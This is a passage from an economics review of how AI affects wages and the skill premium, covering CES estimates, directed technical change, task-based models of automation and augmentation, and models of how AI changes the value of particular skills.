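An elasticity of one corresponds to θ = 0, and the estimate of −0.118 is almost twelve standard errors below that. But the standard error of 0.010 is calculated as if α and β were known, although Luduvice and Pinheiro set them from outside estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in α and β makes the standard error about four times as large. The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity is then roughly 0.84 to 0.96, close to one but still below it.

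Luduvice and Pinheiro also re-estimated the model on 500 resampled versions of the data, which gave a range of 0.76 to 0.95 for the elasticity. The upper end is an artefact. They excluded values of θ within 0.05 of zero because the formula divides by θ, and this ruled out any elasticity between 0.95 and 1.05. None of the 500 estimates was above one, but every search started on the side where AI and skilled labour are complements, and Luduvice and Pinheiro acknowledge that this weakens the evidence. Two other checks give the original estimate more support. It does not change when the excluded band is removed, and the model fits the data considerably worse when θ is positive.

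The sample is a bigger problem, because the estimation has 60 usable years but the conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013, which leaves eleven annual observations. Starting those conditions in 1995, 2000 or 2005 gives elasticities between 0.89 and 0.92. Luduvice and Pinheiro present this as evidence of robustness, but it also suggests that the estimate mainly describes computers, since very few of the computers firms bought in 1995 ran anything like today's AI. Leaving out any one of the AI conditions also hardly changes θ, whereas leaving out the condition on wage bills, labour's share or output pushes it to the edge of the excluded band.

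The difference between an elasticity of 0.89 and an elasticity of 1 has little practical effect. If the amount of AI doubles relative to skilled labour and equipment, AI's share of the bundle's income falls from 2.4% to 2.2% with the lower elasticity and stays at 2.4% with the higher one.

In this model, the skill premium is proportional to Z^(ρ−θ) when everything except AI is constant, so more AI raises the premium whenever θ is below ρ. With ρ at 0.630, this holds for any elasticity below 2.7, not just below one. AI could therefore be a fairly good substitute for skilled workers and their equipment, with an elasticity of 2, and still raise skilled workers' pay relative to that of unskilled workers. Within this model, the prediction of a higher premium is much safer than the description of AI as a complement, because it holds over a wider range of elasticities.

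### A lower price and a larger weight

Luduvice and Pinheiro put the estimates into a model of the whole economy, with investment and taxes, and compare two long-run changes. One halves the price of AI capital. The other doubles its weight, m, from 2.4% to 4.8%, which they interpret as wider use of AI in production.

| | Halve the price | Double the weight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.00% | −1.87% | −0.01% |
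| AI capital | +89% | +81% | +245% |
| Skill premium (initially 1.819) | 1.849 | 1.726 | 1.781 |
| Skilled workers' consumption | +1.83% | −5.01% | −1.68% |
| Unskilled workers' consumption | +0.36% | −0.68% | 0.00% |

A rough calculation supports the first column. AI capital earns about 1.3% of output in the model, so increasing it by 89% should raise output by around 0.8%. Additional investment in other capital can account for the rest.

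The fall in output in the second column is harder to accept because, as with Espinal Maya's formula, the result depends on the unit in which D is measured. Luduvice and Pinheiro explain the fall by saying that a larger weight makes the economy depend more on an input it has little of. With an elasticity of one, which is close to the estimate, the bundle is Z = X^(1−m) · D^m. If X is 1 and the economy has half a unit of AI, doubling m from 2.4% to 4.8% lowers Z by 1.6%. If the same AI is counted in units a tenth as large, D is 5 and the same doubling raises Z by 3.9%.

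Luduvice and Pinheiro reduce this problem by dividing each input by its sample average. The weight then equals AI's share of the bundle's income when all inputs are at their averages, and it no longer matters whether D counts single servers or thousands. But the effect of changing the weight still depends on the reference point. If AI and X are both at their reference levels, doubling m has no immediate effect on Z. If AI is above its reference level relative to X, doubling m raises Z. Using 2024 as the reference would give a different result from using an average over decades when the stock was much smaller. The loss persists when Luduvice and Pinheiro vary the elasticity and the depreciation rate, but neither test changes the reference point.

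The price experiment does not have this weakness, because halving the price lets the same resources buy twice as much AI, whatever unit AI is measured in. It is the better guide to what AI progress would do in this model. The weight experiment also makes firms use AI more intensively even when this lowers output. In task-based models, where weights depend on which tasks firms give to machines, firms would normally hand over a task only if that reduced their costs.

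### How the nesting decides the sign

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, predict the opposite effect on relative pay from a similar function. They pair industrial robots, R, with unskilled workers and AI with skilled workers:

Y = K^α · [b(uL_U^τ + (1 − u)R^τ)^(ρ/τ) + (1 − b)(sL_S^θ + (1 − s)D^θ)^(ρ/θ)]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here b, u and s are weights. As in the Cleveland model, AI raises the skill premium if θ is below ρ and lowers it if θ is above ρ. More AI displaces skilled workers, but it also adds to the work that they and AI do together, some of which replaces unskilled work. If AI replaces skilled workers more easily than this joint work replaces unskilled work, skilled workers bear more of the loss.

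Bloom and colleagues set ρ at 1/3 and θ at 1/2, which gives elasticities of 1.5 and 2, so the premium must fall. They took ρ from the literature but had no estimate for θ, so they chose a value that made AI a poorer substitute for skilled workers than robots are for unskilled ones. They considered only positive exponents, which ruled out an elasticity of 0.89.

In their simulation, the premium falls from 2.00 without AI to 1.70 when the AI stock is half as large as the stock of robots, and to 1.52 when it is twice as large. The exponents determine that the premium falls, but the size of the fall depends on the units used. The published figures come from counting people individually and AI in dollars. If AI were counted in thousands of dollars, with the same weights, the premium in the first case would fall only from 2.00 to 1.99.

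The following table shows how much the results depend on the choice of nest. In the first three rows, AI initially earns 20% of its nest's income, and the amount of AI then doubles while all other inputs stay the same.

| Where AI enters | Elasticity between AI and its partner | Elasticity between the two groups' nests | Change in skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skilled labour, Cleveland values | 0.89 | 2.7 | +10.6% |
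| With skilled labour, Bloom's values | 2 | 1.5 | −2.6% |
| With unskilled labour, Cleveland values | 0.89 | 2.7 | −9.5% |
| Beside a composite of both groups | any | any | none |

Moving AI from one nest to the other reverses the sign of the effect, even if both elasticities stay the same. Assuming in advance which workers AI is grouped with therefore settles much of the question. Neither paper tests this assumption. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the elasticities but restrict AI to the skilled nest, while Bloom and colleagues choose both the nest and the elasticities.

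Katz and Jung, in *The Macroeconomic effects of generative AI*, combine two groups of workers, such as more and less educated ones, in a single labour composite and let generative AI raise the productivity of each group separately. Using data for 67 countries, with traffic to AI platforms as the measure of use, they find productivity gains for most groups and no significant change in substitution between them. These results are compatible with either group gaining more than the other. But generative AI spread only after 2022, so a shift in relative pay could easily fail to show up in a few years of national data.

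Whether AI raises or lowers the relative pay of cognitive workers also affects whether governments should tax or subsidise it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers and that traditional capital raises it. They cite empirical work in support rather than estimating the effect themselves. In their model, the government wants to redistribute income without encouraging people to switch to the other group's kind of job. The best policy is to subsidise AI while cognitive workers are better paid, because AI narrows the pay gap, and to tax it once it has made manual jobs attractive to cognitive workers. If AI raised relative cognitive pay, as in the Cleveland estimates, both recommendations would be reversed.

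*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects more broadly that such functions treat substitution as a fixed property of the technology, although the same technology may replace workers in one firm and complement them in another, depending on how each firm organises its tasks. An average elasticity of 0.89 could come from an economy in which AI replaces junior analysts at half the firms and makes them more valuable at the rest.

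### When the supply of skills directs invention

The models so far also take the technology itself as given. Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which he developed in a 2002 paper, *Directed Technical Change*, explains it by what inventors find profitable. Suppose each group of workers has its own multiplier, A_S or A_U:

Y = [(A_S·L_S)^ρ + (A_U·L_U)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

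The skill premium is then

w_S/w_U = (A_S/A_U)^((σ−1)/σ) · (L_S/L_U)^(−1/σ)

If the multipliers are fixed, more skilled workers always lower the premium. But inventors respond to the change in supply. Acemoglu (2016), in *Economic Growth Lectures 12 and 13*, describes two incentives. Inventors prefer technologies whose products sell at a high price, which favours the scarce group, and technologies with many users, which favours the abundant one. If both kinds of technology cost the same to invent, the profit from inventing for skilled workers relative to unskilled workers is

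(A_S/A_U)^(−1/σ) · (L_S/L_U)^((σ−1)/σ)

Inventors work on the more profitable kind until this ratio equals one, which gives the relative-technology equation:

A_S/A_U = (L_S/L_U)^(σ−1)

Substituting it into the equation for the premium gives the long-run result:

w_S/w_U = (L_S/L_U)^(σ−2)

So if σ is greater than 2, a rise in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers eventually raises the skill premium. If the two kinds of technology differ in cost, each equation gains a constant factor, but the exponents stay the same. The table shows what happens when the ratio doubles.

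| σ | Premium with fixed technology | A_S/A_U after inventors respond | Premium in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −37% | × 1.41 | −29% |
| 2 | −29% | × 2 | no change |
| 2.5 | −24% | × 2.83 | +41% |

In every row, inventors' response leaves skilled workers better off than fixed technology would, even when σ is below one. In that case, the ratio A_S/A_U falls as skilled workers become more numerous, but the lower ratio raises skilled workers' relative pay because the two groups are gross complements. An earlier version of the theory, *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1997), describes the path in the last row, where the premium drops when more skilled workers arrive and later rises, possibly above its original level.

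The elasticities in the AI models fall on both sides of the threshold. Bloom and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.5 between the two groups' nests, and Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate 2.7. Neither is exactly the σ in this theory, because the nests also contain machines, but with values this far apart, the long-run effect of training more graduates is uncertain.

Directed technical change is another reason a multiplier fitted to the stock of AI may not be stable. The multiplier on skilled workers, φ, is A_S in this theory. If a country trains many more analysts, software companies have more reason to build AI tools for them, and φ can rise even if D stays the same. An economist who estimates φ(D) during that expansion would attribute to the amount of AI a gain that came partly from the larger market for those tools. Predictions based on that estimate would then overstate the effects of AI after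 the supply of analysts stopped growing.

The theory fits specialised tools better than general ones. It assumes that inventors choose between technology for skilled workers and technology for unskilled workers, which is reasonable for a program that reads medical scans. A company that sells the same language model to lawyers and warehouse staff does not face quite that choice, although it still decides which uses to train and test the model for. The equations also cover only technology that makes a group more productive at its own work. If inventors want to replace expensive workers instead, a scarcity of skilled labour can make automating skilled work more attractive.

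## Augmentation when work is divided into tasks

Task-based models specify what each group of workers does, whereas the functions above only have a term for each group. Acemoglu and colleagues give a general version in *Tasks at work*, where AI can make a group better at its tasks, take tasks away from it or create new ones. Each of these changes affects wages differently.

### From tasks to a production function

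The model starts from a set of tasks, such as entering invoices or settling disputes with suppliers. The output of task x is

y(x) = A_k·ψ_k(x)·k(x) + Σ_g A_g·ψ_g(x)·ℓ_g(x)

where ℓ_g(x) is the labour that group g puts into the task and k(x) is the capital. The term ψ_g(x) measures how good the group is at this particular task. A_g multiplies everything the group does, so it is the counterpart of φ. A_k and ψ_k(x) have the same roles for capital, and ψ_k(x) is zero if no machine can do the task.

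Because the terms are added, workers and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Total output y is a CES function of all the tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, below one, so the tasks are gross complements. For example, if an office enters twice as many invoices but settles no more disputes, its output less than doubles.

Under competition, each task goes to the producer with the lowest unit cost. That cost is w_g/(A_g·ψ_g(x)) for group g and 1/(A_k·ψ_k(x)) for capital, with the price of capital set at 1. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and enters 60 invoices in that time, at 50 cents each. An accountant earns $60 an hour and is faster, entering 80, but each invoice costs 75 cents. Software enters invoices for 20 cents each, so it gets that task. Suppose also that no software can settle disputes, and that the clerk settles two an hour and the accountant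 six. A dispute then costs $15 with the clerk and $10 with the accountant, so the accountant gets the disputes.

A group's task share, Γ_g, adds up the tasks that it wins. If the group is equally good at all of them, with ψ_g(x) = 1, the task share is simply the fraction of all tasks that it performs. Otherwise, tasks the group finds harder count for more, because they take more of its time. Wages and output are then

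w_g = (y/ℓ_g)^(1/λ) · A_g^(1−1/λ) · Γ_g^(1/λ)

y = [Γ_k^(1/λ)·(A_k·k)^(1−1/λ) + Σ_g Γ_g^(1/λ)·(A_g·ℓ_g)^(1−1/λ)]^(λ/(λ−1))

The second equation is a CES function whose weights are outcomes of the model. Because they depend on wages and on what machines can do, a modeller cannot simply double AI's weight as Luduvice and Pinheiro did. When machines take over a task, capital's weight rises. An ordinary CES function would have to represent the takeover as a rise in A_k, which raises every group's wage.

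### Why a more productive group can earn less

Acemoglu and colleagues first assume that groups do not compete for tasks, so each does work that no other group and no machine can do. Task shares then stay fixed when a group becomes more productive, and its wage changes by

d ln w_g = (1/λ)[d ln y − (1 − λ) d ln A_g]

where d ln stands for a small proportional change. Take an economy without capital in which λ is 0.5 and a group with 20% of income becomes 10% more productive. Output rises by 2%. The group's wage changes by 2 × (2% − 5%), a fall of 6%, while all other wages rise by 2 × 2%, or 4%.

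The group's wage falls because the price of its tasks falls. It now supplies 10% more of them, but total output has grown by only 2%, and firms have little use for the extra work without more of everything else. The price of a task changes by 1/λ times the growth of total output minus the growth of that task, here 2 × (2% − 10%), or −16%. Each worker does 10% more work but is paid 16% less per unit. The average wage, weighted by income, still rises by 2%, so the other groups receive more than the whole gain.

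This case is like that of the analysts, with other workers in place of software. The earlier formula, 1 − s/σ, gives the same answer if s is everyone else's share of income and σ is λ, since 1 − 0.8/0.5 = −0.6. A tool that made all workers 10% more productive would raise every wage by 10%, but if only this group had the tool, its pay would fall.

The percentages are approximations for small changes. In the exact solution to the example, the group's wage falls by 5.7% and other wages rise by 3.7%. If the group's productivity doubled, its wage would fall by 38% and other wages would rise by 23%.

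The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that λ = 0.5, a value Acemoglu and colleagues take from a study of Danish manufacturing. At λ = 0.8 the group's wage would not change, and at higher values it would rise. The second is that there is no capital. If capital earns 40% of income and firms can buy more at a constant price, output rises by 3.3% and the group's wage falls by only 3.3%.

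### Losing tasks and gaining new ones

Automation changes the task share. If machines take over some of a group's tasks, its wage changes by

d ln w_g = (1/λ)[d ln y − d ln Γ_g^auto]

where d ln Γ_g^auto is the proportion of its task share that the group loses. The loss counts in full, whereas only a fraction 1 − λ of a productivity gain counts against the wage in the equation for augmentation.

Suppose a group of workers with 20% of income loses 10% of its task share to machines that do the work 30% more cheaply, a saving that Acemoglu and colleagues base on industrial robots. The average wage rises by 0.2 × 10% × 30%, or 0.6%. Many forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use the same calculation. Output rises by 2.3%, but part of the increase pays for the machines. The group's wage falls by 15.4%, while other wages rise by 4.6%. If the machines saved almost nothing, the group's wage would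 fall by about 16% and the average wage would barely rise. Acemoglu and colleagues call such machines "so-so" technologies.

New tasks add to a group's share:

d ln w_g = (1/λ)[d ln y − d ln M + d ln Γ_g^new]

M is the total number of tasks. If the group's share grows by 10% and the new tasks are worth 30% more than they cost, its wage rises by 16.6%. Other wages fall by 3.4%, because production now depends on more tasks and each old task has less weight. This fall is easy to miss because Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise that new tasks tend to raise everyone's pay. All groups gain in their US estimates, but there the new tasks were spread across the workforce and groups could compete for work.

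The automation result also assumes that firms can buy any number of machines at a constant price. In the lecture slides *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, Autor (2026) uses a simpler model in which λ is 1 and the supply of capital can be fixed. Suppose people do 60% of tasks and machines take over one more percentage point, at half the cost of labour. With a fixed supply of capital, losing one point out of 60 lowers the wage by 1.67% and cheaper production raises it by 0.69%, so the wage falls by about 1%. It would avoid falling only if machines did the tasks for less than a fifth of what labour costs. If firms can buy more machines at a constant price, the wage rises by about 1.2%. For AI, a fixed supply seems the better assumption until investment in data centres catches up.

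### When AI stops helping and takes over

The cheapest-producer rule also gives the point at which better AI stops assisting a worker with a task and takes it over. AI that helps raises ψ_g(x), while AI that can work alone has a ψ_k(x) of its own. The task changes hands when

1/(A_k·ψ_k(x)) < w_g/(A_g·ψ_g(x))

or in words, when AI alone costs less per unit than the worker with AI.

For example, a translator who earns $40 an hour and translates four pages an hour costs $10 a page. With AI, the translator produces eight pages an hour, at $5 each. AI alone costs $8 a page, including what its mistakes cost the client, so the translator keeps the work. A better model then raises the translator's output to ten pages an hour, at $4 each, but lowers the cost of AI alone to $3 a page. The translator now loses the task despite being more productive, unless the wage drops below $30 an hour. An economist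 who had fitted φ(D) to the earlier years would have predicted further augmentation.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study this choice when work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or can instruct an AI and check the result, repeating this until the AI succeeds. If an attempt takes t^A minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability q, doing the step with AI takes t^A/q minutes of their time on average. The person can also have the AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result, which saves checking but requires every step in the chain to succeed.

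Suppose a job has two steps. A person can do each step by hand in 10 minutes, or spend 4 minutes instructing the AI and checking its work. The table shows the expected minutes of human time.

| AI's success rate per step | Both steps by hand | AI help, both steps checked | AI does both, only the second checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | **20.0** | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| 45% | 20.0 | **17.8** | 19.8 |
| 60% | 20.0 | 13.3 | **11.1** |
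| 90% | 20.0 | 8.9 | **4.9** |

AI help becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 40%. At 50%, the AI takes over the first step completely. Better AI simply helps the worker with both steps only between these two rates.

Chains can also break the cheapest-producer rule. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, considering each of three steps separately assigns the first two to a person, and the work takes 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 15.6, even though the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. The first step is slow by hand and the AI does it reliably, but its output needs a separate check unless the AI also does the middle step. The order of steps matters for the same reason. A firm that would do four steps by hand when easy and hard ones alternate may find it worthwhile to automate half of them when the two easy ones are adjacent.

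Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. People were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring steps, and workflows in which the AI-suitable steps were scattered used AI for less of the work. One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of tasks within occupations, but business processes documented by practitioners showed the same patterns.

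The task model also simplifies by assuming that AI does either all of a task or none of it. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms choose how accurate to make an AI system, and therefore how much of a task to give it. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm stops when the next one would cost more than the labour it saves. For computer vision, Li and colleagues estimate that firms developing their own systems could profitably automate about 11% of the labour cost of suitable tasks, mostly by giving AI part of a task. When many firms share one system, much more work is worth automating, and firms that adopt it typically hand over most of the task. The shared case is probably the better guide, since firms can now rent general-purpose models.

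AI may also take over because it is more accurate alone than with a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how this happens when people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, and so count shared information twice. Once the AI's capability passes a threshold, it makes better decisions alone than a person does with its help. If the person and the AI have largely the same information, the threshold is the person's own ability. Training or a better interface can raise the threshold.

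Current use of AI includes both arrangements. Anthropic (2025) classified 77% of the transcripts from businesses that built Claude into their software as automation and 12% as augmentation, while conversations on Claude.ai were split almost evenly. These labels describe how a user and a model divide the work in one exchange. A lawyer who delegates a summary counts as automating it, even if the lawyer's job and pay stay the same, so the percentages do not measure the share of workers each wage equation applies to.

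### Competition between groups

So far, each group has kept to its own tasks. If groups can compete, one whose wage falls becomes cheaper and wins some tasks from others. This limits its loss and passes part of it on to its competitors, who then compete harder with other groups. Acemoglu and colleagues collect all these rounds in a propagation matrix, Θ:

d ln w = Θ · (d ln y + z)

Here z lists the direct effects on each group, such as −d ln Γ_g^auto for automation. Without competition, Θ has 1/λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the earlier equations.

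Competition also makes it easier to substitute one group for another than one task for another. The elasticity of substitution between two groups is λ plus a term for the tasks that would move from one to the other if their relative wages changed. This term is large when the two groups have similar strengths. In the table, every pair of groups has an elasticity of 2, λ is still 0.5, there is no capital at the start, and the affected group again has 20% of income.

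| Change for the group | Its wage, no competition | Other wages, no competition | Its wage, with competition | Other wages, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more productive in its current tasks | −6.0% | +4.0% | 0.0% | +2.5% |
| 10% more productive in every task | −6.0% | +4.0% | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| Loses 10% of its task share to machines | −15.4% | +4.6% | −3.4% | +1.6% |
| Gains 10% in new tasks | +16.6% | −3.4% | +4.6% | −0.4% |

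Competition does not change the average wage gain in each row, only how that gain is distributed. It also reveals a difference between two kinds of augmentation that looked identical before. A group that improves at every task can take work from other groups, which raises its wage, while one that improves only at the tasks it already does gains no advantage elsewhere, so its wage does not change.

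Applying a multiplier to a whole group, such as A_g or Espinal Maya's φ, assumes the case in the second row. Acemoglu and colleagues say real examples of this case are hard to think of, but suggest technology that improves the sight of visually impaired workers. Most tools are more like a better drill, which helps only with drilling. A general chatbot helps with more tasks than a drill, but competing groups can usually use it too, so it may not give any single group the advantage described in the second row.

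Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when demand for the work of a group of US workers falls directly, the group bears about 45% of the fall. They estimate that competition shifts the rest to other workers, mainly those of similar age and education. The elasticity of substitution is about 2 between workers with college and postgraduate degrees, and 0.95 between college graduates and those who did not finish high school.

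They then use these estimates to compare changes that each raise TFP by 1%. If the change affects college graduates, their wage falls by 27.7% with automation and by 2.9% with augmentation in current tasks, but rises by 2.3% with augmentation in every task. Automation lowers the wage so much more partly because each automated task saves only 30%, so machines have to take over many tasks to raise TFP by 1%. Automation that saved more per task would displace fewer people for the same gain.

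### The US evidence, 1980 to 2016

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the model on 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. To measure automation, they estimated how far robots, specialised machinery and software had reduced labour's share of income in each industry, and assigned the loss to the groups that did the industry's routine work. They measured new tasks by new job titles. By these measures, the average worker lost 19% of their task share to automation and gained 22% from new tasks. Workers without a college degree lost 20% to 30%, while the gains from new tasks went more to highly educated workers.

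Losing 10% of tasks to automation was associated with a 12% fall in a group's wage relative to other groups, while gaining 10% in new tasks was associated with an 8.5% rise. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, automation and new tasks explain 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between groups, while proxies for skill-biased augmentation explain no more than a few percentage points. The 84% figure is somewhat generous because it covers everything in the regression, including controls for education, sex and industry. The task measures themselves contribute 78% to 80% in that regression.

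The small role for augmentation is less certain than the large role for tasks. No direct measure of augmentation exists, so the regressions use indicators for education and sex, which assumes that augmenting technology helps everyone with the same education equally. Those indicators overlap with the task measures because less educated workers did most of the routine work. The indicators and industry controls explain 35% to 40% of the differences when the regression includes new tasks but not automation, and 4% to 6% once automation is added.

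In a fuller calculation, which adds competition between groups for tasks and effects on the general level of wages, automation accounts for 55% of the differences and new tasks for 9%. Automation is estimated to have raised average wages by 4.4% over the whole period but lowered those of high school graduates by 4.3%. Without the competition for tasks, their wages would have fallen by 10.1%.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out two results that the model cannot explain. First, the growing number of graduates should have lowered their relative pay but did not, so demand must have shifted towards them much more than wages alone suggest. The model leaves about 82% of that larger shift unexplained. Second, the model predicts that a 1% fall in demand for a group reduces its hours by at most 0.5%, but the estimates are around 1.4%. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the assumption of competitive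 labour markets is at fault. If some workers earn more than a competitive wage, for example, automation can remove that extra pay as well as the tasks.

### Applying the model to AI

These estimates cover robots, machinery and specialised software, and they assume that automation displaces only people in routine jobs. Generative AI can also draft contracts and write code, so the groups that lost most before 2016 may not be the groups losing most now. The equations could still hold with a new measure of exposure, but the US percentages do not apply to generative AI. The new measure would also have to separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks it helps people do, and which tasks belong in each group changes whenever AI improves or becomes cheaper.

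There is also little reason to expect AI's cost savings to match the 30% figure taken from robots. Larger savings would make wage losses less likely, while smaller ones would make AI a so-so technology. New tasks are even harder to predict. Autor thinks AI in particular may eliminate old tasks faster than it creates new ones, which would lower labour's share of income but not necessarily wages. Job titles would be a slow way to check this, because official lists usually add an occupation only after it has existed for some time.

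The wage equations are also approximations for small changes, but AI could affect a large part of a group's work at once. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group always has some tasks that neither machines nor other groups can do, so no group becomes redundant. In Restrepo's long-run model, where AI can do all valuable work, no group has such tasks.

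## Which skills AI makes more or less valuable

In the task models above, workers who lose a task shift their time to other tasks they can do competitively. In practice, most tasks are bundled into jobs, so a clerk who no longer enters invoices still has to do the rest of the job, which may take more or less skill than the old mix of tasks. AI can also make a task easier without taking it over. Four recent studies model how such changes affect the value of particular skills, and they reach different conclusions about pay inequality.

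### Losing the easy or the hard part of a job

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts from two occupations that lost similar work to computers after 1980. Accounting clerks stopped recording transactions and reconciling bank statements by hand, and inventory clerks stopped compiling inventories and computing prices. This was the easier part of the accounting clerks' job, and the problem-solving that remained took training. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of theirs and were left with counting, weighing and stocking.

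Suppose that calculation scores 4 on a ten-point scale of expertise. If an accounting clerk's other task is solving problems, which scores 8, the job's average score rises from 6 to 8 when a computer takes over the calculation. If an inventory clerk's other task is stocking shelves, which scores 1, the average falls from 2.5 to 1. Fewer people can then do the accounting job and more can do the inventory job, so accounting clerks should become scarcer and better paid, and inventory clerks more numerous and worse paid. US data show this pattern, with wages adjusted for inflation.

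| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly wage | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly wage | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

A change in demand would normally move pay and employment in the same direction. Here they moved in opposite directions, which suggests a change in how many people were able to do the work. But average pay can also fall when lower-paid people join an occupation, even if nobody already in it takes a pay cut.

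The model behind the prediction ranks workers by expertise from 0 to 1, and each worker can do only the tasks at or below their own level. An occupation combines generic tasks, which anyone can do, with expert tasks up to some level of difficulty. Each worker in it has to do all the tasks that machines don't. Automation begins with the easiest expert tasks and moves up. Until it reaches an occupation's hardest task, machines make its workers more productive and nobody new can enter, so the wage rises. Once automation reaches the hardest task, anyone can enter, and the wage drops to that of generic work.

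The drop can be large. With the parameter values that Autor and Thompson use for their illustrations, the wage in an occupation whose hardest task ranks at 0.4 rises by about half as automation advances from 0.2 to just short of 0.4. Once automation reaches 0.4, employment in the occupation almost triples and the wage falls by 29%.

This result depends on the job's tasks staying bundled together. If firms could easily send the hard tasks to specialists, losing the easy tasks would not turn clerks into better-paid experts. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution above one between occupations, so a more productive occupation earns a larger share of total income. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their work grew little as productivity rose, although weak demand alone would not explain why their pay went up.

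For a broader test, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had disappeared or appeared. They scored each task's expertise by how rare the words in its description are and how closely those words belong to one subject. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". The scores are mostly plausible, and electricians rank well above proofreaders. But the method overrates the expertise implied by "mop", because the word seldom appears in print, and underrates a physicist's task of devising tests for materials, because its description uses common words. They reduce such errors with a list of words that most American fourth-graders know.

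Wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost relatively easy tasks, and the reverse happened in occupations that lost relatively hard ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their wages did not fall. This may explain why computers cut employment in routine jobs without consistently cutting pay.

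The evidence covers older software, and AI may not automate the easiest tasks first. For example, a language model can draft a contract but cannot stock a shelf. The economic model allows automation in any order, so highly trained occupations could be among the first to lose their hardest tasks to AI.

### When using AI takes skill of its own

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) present two models in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*. Neither includes automation or capital, and AI only gives workers better tools. In one model, they assume that using AI takes special expertise and that progress in AI widens the range of tasks in which this expertise helps.

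To illustrate the mechanism with an invented example, suppose every task earns an equal share of total income, and AI doubles the output of people who know how to use it, in the tasks where it works. Others get nothing from it. AI then improves from working in 20% of tasks to working in 30%. The table compares an economy in which 20% of workers have AI expertise with one in which 30% do. Before the improvement, everyone in each economy earns the same wage.

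| Effect of better AI | 20% have AI expertise | 30% have AI expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +4% | +7% |
| Wage of workers with AI expertise | +56% | +7% |
| Wage of everyone else | −9% | +7% |

If only 20% of workers have AI expertise, there are too few of them for the larger set of AI tasks, so their pay rises steeply while the other workers crowd into the remaining tasks. If 30% have it, there are enough experts for every AI task, so output rises more and no pay gap opens. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, too, a larger supply of AI expertise increases the productivity gain and weakens the rise in inequality. This gives governments that expect better AI a reason to train people to use it.

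The result depends on how much people can get from AI without training. The assumption that they get nothing seems reasonable for a tool that an engineer has to build into a company's systems. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions in plain English.

The other model concerns ordinary skills. AI tools change which tasks workers can do, and workers then choose among those tasks based on pay. Agrawal and colleagues find that productivity depends mostly on tasks with very few workers, and wage inequality mostly on how many workers crowd into a few tasks.

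Another invented example helps explain why. A hundred people do ten tasks, and each task again earns an equal share of income, which the people doing it divide among themselves. The last column gives the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th.

| Workers per task | Output | 90–10 wage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every task | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 in one task, 11 in each of the others | 87 | 1.0 |
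| 28 in one task, 8 in each of the others | 91 | 3.5 |

Every task counts equally towards output, however few people do it, so a task with almost no workers limits how much the other tasks can add to output. If the tasks were stronger complements, with an elasticity between tasks (λ) of 0.5, output would be only 55 in the second row but still 86 in the third.

In a measure of inequality, by contrast, every worker counts equally. The specialist in the second row earns eleven times as much as anyone else but is only one person in a hundred. In the third row, 28 people earn less than a third of what the others do. The specialist's wage does not affect the 90–10 ratio, but the mean log deviation, which includes everyone, also ranks the third row as more unequal. This measure is the average gap between the log of the mean wage and the log of each worker's wage, and it is 0.07 in the second row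 and 0.13 in the third.

So the effect of an AI tool depends on which tasks it lets people move into. If it enables ten more people to do the specialist's job, output can rise by up to 16% while most people's relative pay hardly changes. If it gives the 28 crowded workers access to other tasks, the main effect is on inequality. A single improvement in AI may have some of both effects, and Agrawal and colleagues find that productivity and inequality can move in the same direction at some stages of progress and in opposite directions at others.

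### When AI lowers the skill a task requires

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) presents the most detailed of the models and the only one to quantify AI's future effect on wages. In this model, besides augmenting or automating a task, AI can simplify it so that a person needs less skill to do it well.

Workers have five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. More skill makes a worker somewhat more productive at everything. A worker who falls short of a task's requirements also pays a penalty, which grows with the square of the shortfall. If h is the worker's level in one skill and r is the level the task requires, on a scale from 1 to 7, the penalty multiplies productivity by

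exp[−0.044·(r − h)²] whenever h is below r

The table shows what this means for a single skill, and what happens if AI lowers the requirement by one step.

| Steps below the requirement | Productivity relative to a qualified worker | Gain from simplification by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none |
| 1 | 96% | +4% |
| 2 | 84% | +14% |
| 3 | 67% | +25% |

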